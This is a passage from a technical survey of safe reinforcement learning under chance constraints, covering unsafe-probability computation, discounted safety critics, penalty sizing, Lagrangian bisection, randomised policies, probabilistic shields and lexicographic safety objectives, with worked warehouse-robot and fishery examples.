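The constraint Wagener and colleagues impose is slightly different because they discount the cost. They prove that it is equivalent to bounding a weighted average of the unsafe probabilities over all horizons $h$, with weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^h$ that favour short horizons. As with any discounted cost, the guarantee for a particular horizon $T$ is therefore weaker, so the unsafe probability is at most $\delta/\gamma^T$ rather than $\delta$.

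### Computing the risk of a given policy

Suppose the designer knows the transition probabilities and wants the unsafe probability of one policy. Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, calculate the probability that an agent hits a forbidden set before it reaches its target. Let the matrix $Q$ hold the policy's transition probabilities among the states that belong to neither set, and let $\kappa(s)$ be the probability of stepping from $s$ straight into the forbidden set. If the agent is certain to leave these in-between states eventually, the unsafe probabilities for all starting states are

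$$\rho^\pi = (I + Q + Q^2 + \cdots)\,\kappa .$$

The sum in brackets gives the expected number of visits to each state, and $\kappa$ gives the probability of moving from each state to an unsafe one in a single step. For instance, a robot on an icy ramp might stay where it is with probability 0.9 at each step, reach the dock with probability 0.08 and slide into the pit with probability 0.02. It spends ten steps on the ramp on average, so its unsafe probability is $10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$.

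To find the lowest unsafe probability that any policy can achieve, the designer lets the agent choose the least dangerous action in each state. Write $V(s)$ for this minimum when the agent starts in $s$. Then

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in U,\\[2pt] \displaystyle\min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a fixed horizon, this is a simple backward calculation. At the last step, $V_H$ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in safe ones. Each earlier $V_t$ follows from $V_{t+1}$, and after $H$ rounds the answer is exact. With no time limit, the same unknown $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, which may have many solutions.

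### What a "wait" action does to the equation

Suppose both aisles in the warehouse are closed. At the junction the robot can take the short cut, with its 0.02 chance of falling into the pit, or wait, which leaves it at the junction. With $V(\text{pit}) = 1$ and $V(\text{dock}) = 0$, the equation becomes

$$V(\text{junction}) = \min\{V(\text{junction}),\ 0.02\}.$$

Every number from 0 to 0.02 satisfies it. The true minimum is 0, because the robot can stay safe by waiting forever, although it then delivers no parcels.

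The lowest probability of ever entering $U$ is the smallest non-negative solution of the equation. We can see this by starting with a guess $V^0$ that is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. After $n$ rounds, $V^n(s)$ is the lowest achievable probability of entering $U$ within $n$ steps. It never decreases as $n$ grows, and it never exceeds any non-negative solution $W$, because $V^0 \le W$ and applying the right-hand side preserves that order. For finite sets of states and actions, $V^n$ converges to the lowest probability of ever entering $U$. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (Varonka and Watanabe, 2025) gives this standard result for both the minimum and the maximum.

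Iteration that starts above the true probabilities can converge to a wrong solution. If the first guess for the junction is 1, one round lowers it to 0.02, where it stays. Any non-negative solution $W$ is still an upper bound on the unsafe probability of a policy that always picks an action attaining the minimum. A designer who gets 0.02 at the junction therefore has a valid guarantee, but won't learn that 0 was achievable.

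Varonka and Watanabe also describe when the equation has only one solution, which repeated application finds from any starting guess. This happens when there are no end components. An end component is a set of states in which the agent can move around forever without any chance of leaving, and the waiting loop is the simplest example. When end components exist, the designer can merge them all into one safe sink with value 0, since an agent that can stay among safe states forever has no need to run any risk. For a fixed policy, *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) similarly ensures a single solution by setting the value to 0 wherever the probability of reaching the target set is 0.

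Even with a unique solution, it can be hard to know when to stop iterating. Suppose the robot is trapped on a floor that gives way with probability 0.001 at each step, so it is certain to fall eventually. The first two iterations give 0.001 and 0.001999, so a program that stops when the change drops below 0.001 would report a risk of about 0.2 per cent instead of 100 per cent. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes the remedy, interval iteration, which keeps a lower and an upper estimate and stops only when they are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Their midpoint is then within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability. In the robot example, the upper estimate stays at 1, so the program continues until the lower estimate is within $2\varepsilon$ of 1.

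### What discounting distorts

These repairs need a known model. An agent that learns from experience usually trains a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the unsafe probability after taking a given action in a given state. The usual way to make the critic's equation well behaved is to discount it. *Recovery RL* (2020), for example, uses

$$Q(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\,\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

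where $c$ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in safe ones, and $a'$ is the policy's next action. The factor $1-c(s)$ ends the calculation at the first violation, so it plays the part of absorption. If $\tau$ is the step at which the first violation happens, $Q$ equals the expected value of $\gamma^\tau$, with 0 for runs that stay safe.

With $\gamma < 1$, each update shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate critics by at least the factor $\gamma$. This makes the update a contraction, so it has exactly one solution. At the blocked junction, the equation for the minimum becomes $V = \gamma \min\{V, 0.02\}$, which only 0 satisfies. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a discount for the same reason, but its method tracks how close the agent comes to the unsafe set rather than the probability of entering it.

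The drawback is that late failures look harmless. An action that leads to certain failure at step 100 can look safer than one that has a 5 per cent chance of failure at step 1 and is safe afterwards.

| Discount factor | Certain failure at step 100 | 5% chance of failure at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.048 |
| 0.97 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| 0.99 | 0.366 | 0.050 |
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.050 |
| 1 (no discount) | 1 | 0.050 |

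At $\gamma = 0.95$, the action certain to end in disaster scores one eighth as high as the usually safe action, so it looks safer. A rule that permits only scores below 0.01 would allow the disastrous action and forbid the usually safe one. The ranking is correct only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.97, and even at 0.99 the score for the certain failure is far too low.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) interprets one minus the discounted score as the exact probability that the agent stays safe until a random end, if the episode ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$ whatever the agent does. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the end comes after 19 steps on average, and only 0.6 per cent of episodes last until step 100. The discounted score is the right quantity if the real task stops at random at about that rate, but for a robot that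 works fixed shifts of 100 steps, it describes a different and much shorter job.

*λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robot safety, also treats the discount factor $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues, and notes that the value converges to the undiscounted safety value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But a $\gamma$ close to 1 slows learning. At $\gamma = 0.999$, each update may reduce the error by as little as 0.1 per cent.

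For any discount factor above 0, the exact score is 0 if and only if the unsafe probability is 0, so a perfect discounted critic could still identify the actions that carry no risk. A learned critic always has some error, and an error of 0.01 would make certain failure at step 100 indistinguishable from no failure.

A fixed horizon avoids the problem because the backward calculation ends after $H$ rounds and needs no contraction. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a fixed horizon with neural networks, and needs no discount factor for its values to converge. Its method still allows discounting, which can provide a denser learning signal and encourage the agent to reach its goal sooner. With a fixed horizon, the critic must take the remaining time as an input, which gives it more to learn.

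### Learning without a discount

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, keep the unlimited horizon and drop the discount. They restrict themselves to deterministic transitions, where each action has one outcome. From any state, the agent can then either avoid the unsafe set forever or not at all. Their critic $b(s,a)$ is 0 if the agent can still stay safe after taking action $a$, and 1 if failure has become unavoidable. It satisfies

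$$b(s,a) = \mathbb{1}(s \in U) + \mathbb{1}(s \notin U)\, \min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

The waiting loop causes the same problem as before. Suppose the shortcut now always ends in the pit. The equation for waiting at the junction is $b = \min\{b, 1\}$, which both 0 and 1 satisfy. If the critic settles on 1, it assigns a robot that is standing still a probability of 1 of entering the pit.

Castellano and colleagues characterised every solution. One, which they call spurious, labels everything unsafe. In every other solution, the states with at least one action labelled 0 form a set that the agent can stay inside forever by never choosing an action labelled 1. No policy can enter this set from outside. The solution may therefore label some safe states as unsafe, but it never labels a doomed state as safe. This fits the general rule that wrong solutions overstate the minimum risk, since a state labelled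 0 then has a true minimum risk of at most 0, and therefore exactly 0.

To keep the learner away from the spurious solution, Castellano and colleagues give it a set of state-action pairs that they know to be safe, such as those near a stable operating point, and fix their labels at 0. The agent then collects experience by choosing at random among the actions it currently classifies as safe. A neural network labels the observed transitions using the right-hand side of the equation, trains until it reproduces every label, and computes the labels again. This repeats until the labels are consistent across the whole dataset.

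Castellano and colleagues tested the method on balancing a simulated pendulum upright, where falling past the horizontal counted as failure. The known safe data was a small grid of states and actions near the upright position. Over 10,000 training episodes, the learner failed far less often than a standard discounted critic with $\gamma = 0.9999$, and its final policy was almost perfectly safe. The discounted critic matched it only with the strictest thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from. They argue that nobody has a simple rule for choosing the threshold for a given discount factor.

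They describe the resulting critics as correct by design, which goes too far. The theorem applies to functions that satisfy the equation in every state, whereas the network satisfies it only on the transitions it has seen. The pendulum's state also has just two components, angle and speed, so the test is weak evidence about larger problems. With random transitions, a yes-or-no label for any possibility of failure would be the same for a risk of 0.02 as for 0.9, so the method suits problems where zero risk is attainable.

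### What happens after a failure

Treating unsafe states as absorbing suits a crash better than an overheated building. If the simulation stops when the building first gets too warm, the controller never learns how to cool it down, and the objective leaves out the cost of electricity for the rest of the day. The flag $b_t$ works better here because it records that the limit was broken without changing how the building behaves.

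The designer must also choose the reward in an absorbing state. Wagener and colleagues set it to 0 and assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can never get more reward by failing than by continuing. If rewards are negative, as when each step is penalised for using fuel, a reward of 0 is better than continuing, and maximising reward may produce a policy that enters an unsafe state to avoid further penalties.

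*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which an agent receives a penalty of 1 for every move until it reaches an absorbing state. The goal is two moves away and the unsafe state is one move away. If the move into the unsafe state has only the usual penalty, the best policy heads straight there, for a total penalty of 1 instead of 2. The agent prefers the goal only if the penalty for that move exceeds 2.

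Simulated robot tasks have no common rule for the reward on the step where the robot fails. In the experiments of *SafeExplorer* (2026), the two-legged HalfCheetah received a penalty of 1 when it failed, and the four-legged Go1 received 0. The Ant, also four-legged, still received its usual bonus of 1 for being "healthy", minus the costs of movement and contact. The incentive to avoid falling may therefore be very different for two algorithms tested on different robots.

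Some designers make the absorbing state unpleasant instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) charges the agent $C$ at every step after a failure and works out how large $C$ must be when transitions are deterministic. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and a dangerous action leads to failure within $H^*$ steps. At best, the agent earns $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and then pays $C$ forever, whereas a safe action guarantees at least $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action wins if

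$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is about 0.11 when failure follows within 10 steps, 1.7 within 100 steps and 151 within 500. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) also concludes that the penalty must grow exponentially when failure lies far beyond the agent's time horizon. It also covers failures that are not absorbing, where the penalty must be even larger to cancel the reward the agent can collect after it recovers.

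With random transitions the size of the penalty also depends on how much the agent can influence its risk. Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose a reward for unsafe states of

$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\Big\},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards. $D$ is the longest expected time that any policy takes to reach an absorbing state. $C$ now stands for "controllability", the smallest difference in safety between any two policies, each pair compared in the state where they differ most. They prove that with any lower reward, the best policies also have the lowest unsafe probability.

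For the warehouse robot choosing between the long aisle and the short cut, $D = 1$ and $C = 0.02$, so the formula gives $-10/0.02 = -500$. This is more than enough, since any penalty above 240 keeps the robot off the short cut. If we add the side aisle, the formula no longer gives a finite penalty, because the two aisles are equally safe and $C$ is therefore 0. A penalty just above 240 would still work.

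## Maximising reward under a bound on the unsafe probability

With a joint chance constraint, the designer states the acceptable risk $\delta$ and an algorithm searches for the penalty for failure, so the designer does not have to guess it. The 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues shows how to find the best policy to any desired accuracy when the horizon is fixed and the model is known.

### Searching for the multiplier

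The method pays the agent a bonus $\lambda$ at the end of every run that stayed safe. For a fixed $\lambda$, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(1 - \rho(\pi)\big),$$

so $\lambda$, a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of safety in units of reward. Because the flag $b$ shows whether the run has been safe so far, ordinary dynamic programming solves this problem. Without discounting, the values are

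$$W_H(s,b) = \lambda b, \qquad W_t(s,b) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{t+1}\big(s',\, b \cdot \mathbb{1}(s' \notin U)\big) \Big\}.$$

Once the flag $b$ is 0, the agent has lost the bonus, so the values no longer depend on $\lambda$. A program can therefore compute the $b = 0$ half of the table once and recompute only the $b = 1$ half for each new $\lambda$.

It matters that the agent can lose the bonus only once. Suppose one policy fails with probability 0.1 at the first of three steps and stays unsafe, while another fails with probability 0.2 at the last step. If each unsafe step instead reduces the reward by $\lambda$, the expected penalties are $0.3\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$. When the two policies are otherwise equally good, the agent chooses the second, which is more likely to fail, however large $\lambda$ is.

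Schmid and colleagues proved that raising $\lambda$ never makes the best policy riskier and never increases its return. The right value can therefore be found by bisection:

1. Compute the lowest unsafe probability that any policy can achieve, $\rho_{\min}$. If it exceeds $\delta$, no policy meets the bound.
2. Compute the policy with the highest return, ignoring safety. If it meets the bound, there is nothing left to do.
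3. Otherwise, start with a lower limit of 0 for $\lambda$ and an upper limit of $(J_{\max} - J_{\text{safe}})/(\delta - \rho_{\min})$, where $J_{\max}$ is the return from step 2 and $J_{\text{safe}}$ is the return of the policy from step 1.
4. Solve the problem with $\lambda$ halfway between the limits. If the resulting policy is too risky, raise the lower limit to this $\lambda$. If not, bring the upper limit down to it.
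5. Repeat step 4 until the limits are close enough, then combine the policies found at the two limits.

For the warehouse robot with $\delta = 0.01$, the lowest unsafe probability is 0 and the highest return is 9.8. Step 1 ignores reward, so it may return the side aisle, which is worth 4. The upper limit is then $(9.8 - 4)/0.01 = 580$. As with a fixed penalty for falling into the pit, the short cut is optimal whenever $\lambda$ is below 240. The first midpoint, 290, gives the long aisle. The next two, 145 and 217.5, give the short cut, and the fourth, 253.75, gives the long aisle again. The limits close in on 240.

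At 240 the two routes tie, though the long aisle uses none of the permitted risk and the short cut uses twice what the designer permits.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The robot can do better by tossing a fair coin before each trip and taking the short cut on heads. Its unsafe probability is then $0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$, exactly the bound, and its expected return is $0.5 \times 9.8 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.4$. Geibel and Wysotzki's search returns a single policy, so it would choose the long aisle, which has a return of 5.

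In general, step 5 chooses the riskier policy with probability

$$w = \frac{\delta - \rho_{\text{safer}}}{\rho_{\text{riskier}} - \rho_{\text{safer}}}$$

and the safer one otherwise. The agent draws once, at the start, and follows the chosen policy for the whole run.

Plotting each deterministic policy as a point, with its unsafe probability on the horizontal axis and its expected return on the vertical axis, shows why two policies are enough. Choosing among policies at random can achieve any weighted average of these points, so the achievable results fill the smallest convex region containing them. The best result with risk $\delta$ lies on the upper edge of that region. The agent mixes two policies if this result lies on a straight segment between two corners, and needs only one if it lies at a corner. For the robot, the edge runs from the long aisle at $(0, 5)$ to the short cut at $(0.02,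 9.8)$. Its slope, $4.8/0.02 = 240$, is the multiplier that the search was meant to find.

After $M$ halvings, the return of the mixture falls short of the best possible by at most

$$w(1-w)\,(\lambda_{\text{upper}} - \lambda_{\text{lower}})\,(\rho_{\text{riskier}} - \rho_{\text{safer}}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{\lambda_{\text{start}}}{2^M},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{start}}$ is the first upper limit. The robot's mixture is already optimal before the first halving, but the designer needs nine halvings to be sure that it is within 0.01 of the optimum.

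If positions are continuous, the designer first has to divide the space into a grid. Schmid and colleagues did this for a simulated vehicle whose lowest-cost positions lay inside the unsafe region. When the vehicle had to stay safe with probability at least 0.6, their method reached its accuracy target in 20 rounds and found a policy with an average cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the 2015 method of Ono and others, which relies on Boole's inequality. When the required probability was 0.1, the average cost was 1,522 with Schmid and colleagues' method and 4,113 with the 2015 method.

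Whether a coin toss is acceptable depends on what the bound is for. A company that counts accidents per thousand trips would see about ten, as the bound intends. But the bound of 0.01 holds only before the toss. A passenger who saw the coin land on heads would face a risk of 0.02, and could fairly object that this exceeds the agreed limit.

### Flipping a coin in every state

The agent can also toss a coin at each step. Shen, Jiang and colleagues, in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024), analysed a constraint that suits this: whenever the agent is in a safe state, the next $T$ steps must all be safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s,a)$ the probability that the next $T$ steps are safe, if the agent follows the optimal policy afterwards. Their theorem states that,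 in each state, some optimal policy needs only two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ and a coin with probability $w$, which solve

$$\max_{a_1, a_2, w}\; w\,Q(s,a_1) + (1-w)\,Q(s,a_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\,p(s,a_1) + (1-w)\,p(s,a_2) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

They call this a flipping-based policy. The geometry is the same as before, except that the points are actions instead of whole policies. The theorem holds when rewards and dynamics vary continuously and the set of actions is closed and bounded. A similar result holds for expected-cost constraints.

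If the permitted risk $\delta$ is zero, the agent does not need to flip a coin. Randomising between two actions is safe with probability 1 only if both actions are, so the agent can always take the one with the higher return. The robot, for example, takes the long aisle every time. Shen and colleagues proved that a deterministic policy is optimal in this case.

For positive $\delta$, choosing at random between two deterministic policies helps when the best deterministic return is a strictly convex function of the permitted risk. A straight line between two points on the curve then lies above it, so mixing the policies at those points gives a higher return than any single deterministic policy with the same risk. The robot's best deterministic return is a step function, 5 below a risk of 0.02 and 9.8 from there on, and the line joining its values at risks 0 and 0.02 lies above it everywhere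 in between.

Nobody has an efficient way to learn the two actions and the probability of choosing each for every state, so Shen and colleagues use a simpler method. They use an existing algorithm to train several policies, each with a different safety limit, and measure each policy's return and risk. A linear program then picks at most two of the policies and the probability of using each.

In the first test of the flipping-based policy, a point had to travel past two round danger zones to a goal while random disturbances pushed it about. The best deterministic policy went around both zones, earning a mean reward of 0.87 and entering a danger zone in 17 per cent of runs. The flipping-based policy entered one equally often but earned a mean reward of 1.83. It sometimes took the gap between the zones, and offset that risk with a wider detour at other times. The advantage disappeared once the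 permitted risk reached about 22 per cent, because the deterministic policy could then take the gap every time.

They also tested the method on two Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated point robot or car has to reach goals among obstacles. Starting from four standard algorithms, they found that flipping increased the reward wherever the curve of reward against the safety limit was convex, and made no difference elsewhere. These tests limited expected cost, so they are only indirect evidence about chance constraints. In a separate check on 25 trajectories, policies with a higher expected cost also had a higher probability of a collision within 3, 10 or 30 consecutive steps.

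The practical version also departs from the theory. The linear program averages the returns and risks of complete runs, which is correct if the agent tosses the coin once and follows the chosen policy for the whole run. The implementation tosses it again at every step. A robot that can pass a pillar safely on the left or on the right may hit the pillar if it keeps switching between policies, so its actual risk can be far from the average of the two policies' risks. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that using a single fixed coin for all states falls short of their theorem, and that training many policies takes a lot of computation.

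### Failing on purpose

Solving the problem exactly also reveals a flaw in its formulation. Once an agent has entered an unsafe state, entering more of them does not increase the probability being bounded, so the agent pursues reward without regard for safety. If failure loses little reward and the policy's risk is still below the bound, the agent may even fail deliberately.

Schmid and colleagues saw the milder form in another vehicle simulation, where the required probability of staying safe was 0.9. Their policy had an average cost of 7,260, compared with 7,580 for a policy that was penalised for every unsafe step. The difference came from runs in which the vehicle entered the forbidden area. Under the penalised policy it left as fast as it could, while under theirs it carried on through.

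Their fishery example is more worrying. A government sets the fishing effort for 100 time steps and wants the largest total catch, but the stock must stay above 13 units throughout with probability at least 0.75. Below that level the population almost never recovers. The optimal policy is to fish hard early on and, if the stock comes close to collapse, to take whatever is left. The average catch is 130.13 units. With a penalty for every unsafe step, the average catch is 121.69 units, and the optimal policy is to protect the stock until near the end and then deliberately wipe it out, when few steps remain to be penalised.

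Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications. They think the joint chance constraint suits systems that start afresh after each run, repeat the task indefinitely, and no longer need the safety limit once they have broken it, which does not describe a fishery.

Schmid and colleagues (2026) reduce deliberate failure to a single decision with three states: a start, a safe end and an unsafe end. The agent can give up, which gives a reward of 0 and always leads to the unsafe end, or try, which gives a reward of −1 and leads to the safe end half the time. The required probability of safety is 0.25.

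If the agent tries with probability $x$, it ends up safe with probability $x/2$ at an expected cost of $x$. The lowest-cost choice that meets the requirement is $x = 0.5$, so the only optimal policy gives up half the time. Trying every time would double the probability of safety to 0.5. Every successful run costs 1 under either policy, so the optimal policy's lower expected cost comes entirely from the runs that fail.

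### Counting only the cost of safe runs

For an airliner or a delivery robot, the money saved on a failed run is worthless. Schmid and colleagues therefore attach a weight $a$ between 0 and 1 to each complete run. If $C$ is the run's total cost, the new problem is

$$\min_{\pi,\,a}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[a\,C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[a \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{run is safe})\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

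The best choice of weights gives every unsafe run a weight of 0, so unsafe runs that score well no longer improve the objective. No weight exceeds 1, so the actual probability of a safe run is still at least $1-\delta$.

The optimal weight is also 0 for safe runs whose cost exceeds a threshold that depends on $\lambda$. If every safe run had a weight of 1, a robot that had accumulated a high cost could improve its score by driving into a wall, because the cost of its trip would no longer count. With the threshold, a safe run with such a high cost already counts towards neither the cost nor the safety requirement, so the robot gains nothing by crashing.

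The repair removes the incentive to fail but doesn't always create an incentive to succeed. In the three-state example, an agent that always tries can give its safe runs a weight of 0.5, which makes its weighted cost and its weighted probability of safety both 0.25. An agent that gives up half the time, with a weight of 1 on safe runs, gets the same two values. Schmid and colleagues propose breaking such ties with a second optimisation, which maximises the weighted probability of safety at the lowest cost, but this doesn't help here because the weighted probabilities are also equal. They found no measurable ambiguity of this kind in problems with more than a few steps.

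The new objective also ignores how expensive a failure is. This makes sense when the reward measures an aircraft's fuel bill, but not when a failure leads to a large repair bill, which the designer would have to include in some other way.

The method needs more computation because the controller must track the cost so far. In the experiments, the grid combined 50 × 50 positions with 225 cost levels, and each value of $\lambda$ took 80 to 110 seconds. The grid also introduces an error. Schmid and colleagues bounded the resulting loss of safety by a quantity that grows with the horizon and shrinks in proportion to the size of the grid cells, so a designer can compensate by raising the safety requirement by that amount beforehand.

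They tested the repair on a simulated delivery robot that had 15 time steps to reach a target without entering an unsafe area. The robot had to succeed with probability 0.6 while driving as little as possible. Under the standard constraint, it sometimes gave up near the start and otherwise took a long, safe route. With the repair, it took shorter, riskier routes. Over 1,000 simulations, the average cost of a successful delivery was 21.8 under the standard constraint and 19.7 with the repair.

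The same comparison on four other courses, again with a required success probability of 0.6, makes the giving up easy to see:

| Course | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, repaired | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

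The robots that failed under the standard constraint had hardly moved. As a result, the standard policies had a lower average cost over all runs (9.84 compared with 12.53 on the simple course), which is the quantity the standard problem minimises. On another course with a slit in the obstacle, lowering the required success probability under the standard constraint only increased the number of robots that stayed at the start, without reducing the cost of successful deliveries.

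Schmid and colleagues also solved the repaired problem by reinforcement learning. Training took between 91 and 132 minutes, and successful runs had a higher cost than with dynamic programming on every course except the simple one. The learned policy never went through the slit on the course that had one. Reinforcement learning would have an advantage in problems with many dimensions, where a grid becomes too large, but these experiments did not test that.

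### Keeping to the bound during learning

An agent that learns by trial and error may break the bound many times before it finds a good policy. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this with a shield, a program that restricts the agent's choices from the start of training.

The shield adds to the state a risk allowance $q$, which starts at $\delta$. Before learning begins, it needs an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the lowest unsafe probability achievable from each state $s$, which interval iteration can supply. If $\beta(s)$ were below this minimum, the agent could enter a state from which it cannot keep within its allowance.

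At each step the agent chooses the probability $v(a)$ of taking each action, and an allowance $q'(s')$ for every state that might come next. The shield accepts only choices that satisfy

$$q'(s') \ge \beta(s') \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_a v(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q .$$

The first condition gives each state at least the allowance it needs, which is 1 for an unsafe state. The second stops the average allowance from growing. An agent with allowance $q$ therefore has a probability of at most $q$ of being unsafe after the next step. Repeating the argument extends the bound to any number of steps. The argument does not depend on reward or on how well the agent has learned, so even an untrained agent satisfies the bound.

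At the warehouse junction with $q = 0.01$, the pit requires an allowance of 1 and the dock requires 0. The short cut would use $0.02 \times 1 = 0.02$, which exceeds the bound. Tossing a fair coin between the short cut and the long aisle uses exactly 0.01, so the shield permits the policy that returns 7.4. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved in general that, with an exact $\beta$, the best policy inside the shield is also the best policy under the original constraint. With an approximate $\beta$, the return approaches the best possible as $\beta$ gets more accurate, provided that some policy stays strictly below the bound. The shield therefore does not stop an agent from failing on purpose when failing increases its return.

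The main limitation is that the designer has to know the safety dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities of everything that affects safety. The agent can learn the rest. In the Pacman experiment, the shield needed a model of how the ghost moves but not the locations of the coins. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call the assumption strong, and suggest that a future version could learn a cautious estimate of the safety dynamics as it goes along.

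The shield was tested with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a data-streaming task, four grid worlds and Pacman. The bounds ranged from 0.001 to 0.05, and the Pacman model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded agent kept to the bound throughout training and testing, and reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1 in all four grid worlds. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two common algorithms that learn to satisfy a cost limit, also became safe but did not maximise the reward on any task. The shield slowed learning, especially in the two grid worlds where the direct route leads into lava.

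The bound applies to each run separately. In the lava worlds it was 0.01. Training lasted 200,000 steps, with at most 600 steps per run, so there were at least 333 runs. The guarantee therefore allows an average of three or more falls into lava during training. A designer who cannot accept even one fall has to set a much lower bound.

### Reaching a goal at the lowest cost

Pan and colleagues drop the assumption that the designer knows the safety dynamics. Their agent, such as a warehouse vehicle, must reach its target safely with probability at least $p$, at the lowest expected cost. This requirement applies from every state where some policy can meet it. From the other states, the agent aims to maximise its probability of success.

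To estimate the probability of success, they train a value function $V$ that equals $-M$ at the target and $M$ in unsafe states, where $M$ is a positive constant. Everywhere else,

$$V(s) = \min\big\{ g(s),\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\},$$

where $g$ is a positive function that the designer can shape to give the agent useful feedback long before it reaches the target. They proved that whenever $V(s)$ is negative, the probability of success from $s$ is at least $-V(s)/M$.

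This guarantee is conservative. For the short cut with $\gamma = 0.99$, $V = 0.99 \times (-0.98M + 0.02M)$, which guarantees a success probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.98. The discount makes the guarantee much looser for long trips. If the robot is certain to arrive safely after 100 steps, the formula guarantees a success probability of only 0.37.

Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs, where $T$ is the time of arrival. In the 100-step example, this restores the estimate to 1. But the agent must learn the average from its own successes, and if it underestimates the average, it will overestimate its probability of success. Pan and colleagues do not present the corrected figure as a guarantee.

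In states where the corrected estimate is below $p$, the agent then learns only to increase its probability of success. In the other states, it also learns to reduce its cost, and if the two improvements conflict, the algorithm removes the part of each that works against the other. The algorithm does not enforce the requirement at every update. The convergence proof applies to finite problems and guarantees only a locally optimal policy for the approximate objective.

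The experiments used $p = 0.5$. The agent reached its goal in 78 per cent of runs on a navigation task and 89 per cent on a simulated aircraft. With the same amount of training, RC-PPO, an earlier method for deterministic problems, reached the goal in 62 and 74 per cent. On two simulated walking robots with random noise in their actions, the agent succeeded in 80 and 94 per cent of runs.

These rates are so far above 50 per cent that $p$ works more as a tuning parameter than as a limit. On the one-legged Hopper robot, any setting between 0.1 and 0.7 gave a high success rate at a moderate cost, while settings of 0.8 or more raised the cost sharply and hardly improved success. With $p = 0$ the robot barely moved, so its costs were minimal but it rarely reached the goal.

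## Minimising the unsafe probability first and maximising reward second

The search for $\lambda$ fails when the bound $\delta$ is set to $\rho_{\min}$, the lowest unsafe probability that any policy can achieve, because its first upper limit for $\lambda$ has $\delta - \rho_{\min}$ in the denominator. A designer who wants the lowest possible risk therefore needs a different method for the bi-level objective. That method is simpler, and the best policy does not need to randomise.

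Fan and colleagues state their objective, MaxSafe, in two levels:

$$\rho_{\min} = \min_{\pi} \rho(\pi), \qquad \text{then} \qquad \max_{\pi} J(\pi) \ \text{ subject to } \ \rho(\pi) = \rho_{\min}.$$

MaxSafe orders policies lexicographically. It compares the returns of two policies only when their unsafe probabilities are equal, just as a dictionary orders two words by their second letters only when their first letters match.

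The first level is an ordinary MDP in which the agent receives a penalty of 1 when it first enters an unsafe state, and no other rewards or penalties. *RECREG* (2026), which deals with safety rules about the whole history of a run, reaches the same result by penalising the agent 1 at every step it spends in an absorbing unsafe state and applying the discount only to those steps. An unsafe run then has a total penalty of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, regardless of when the violation happens, and a safe run has a penalty of 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 1 and a violation at step 1,000 both give a total penalty of 100. The expected penalty is $\rho(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, so a policy that minimises it also minimises the unsafe probability, without the distortion that ordinary discounting causes.

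### Solving the levels one after the other

Suppose that there are finitely many states and actions, that unsafe states are absorbing, and that there is no time limit. Let $V(s)$ again be the lowest unsafe probability achievable from state $s$. The risk of taking action $a$ first and being as careful as possible afterwards is

$$q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

In each safe state, keep only the actions with the lowest such risk:

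$$M(s) = \{a : q(s,a) = V(s)\}.$$

This rule is an action mask because it removes the other actions from the agent's choice. A policy is among the safest exactly when it obeys the mask in every state it can reach before failing.

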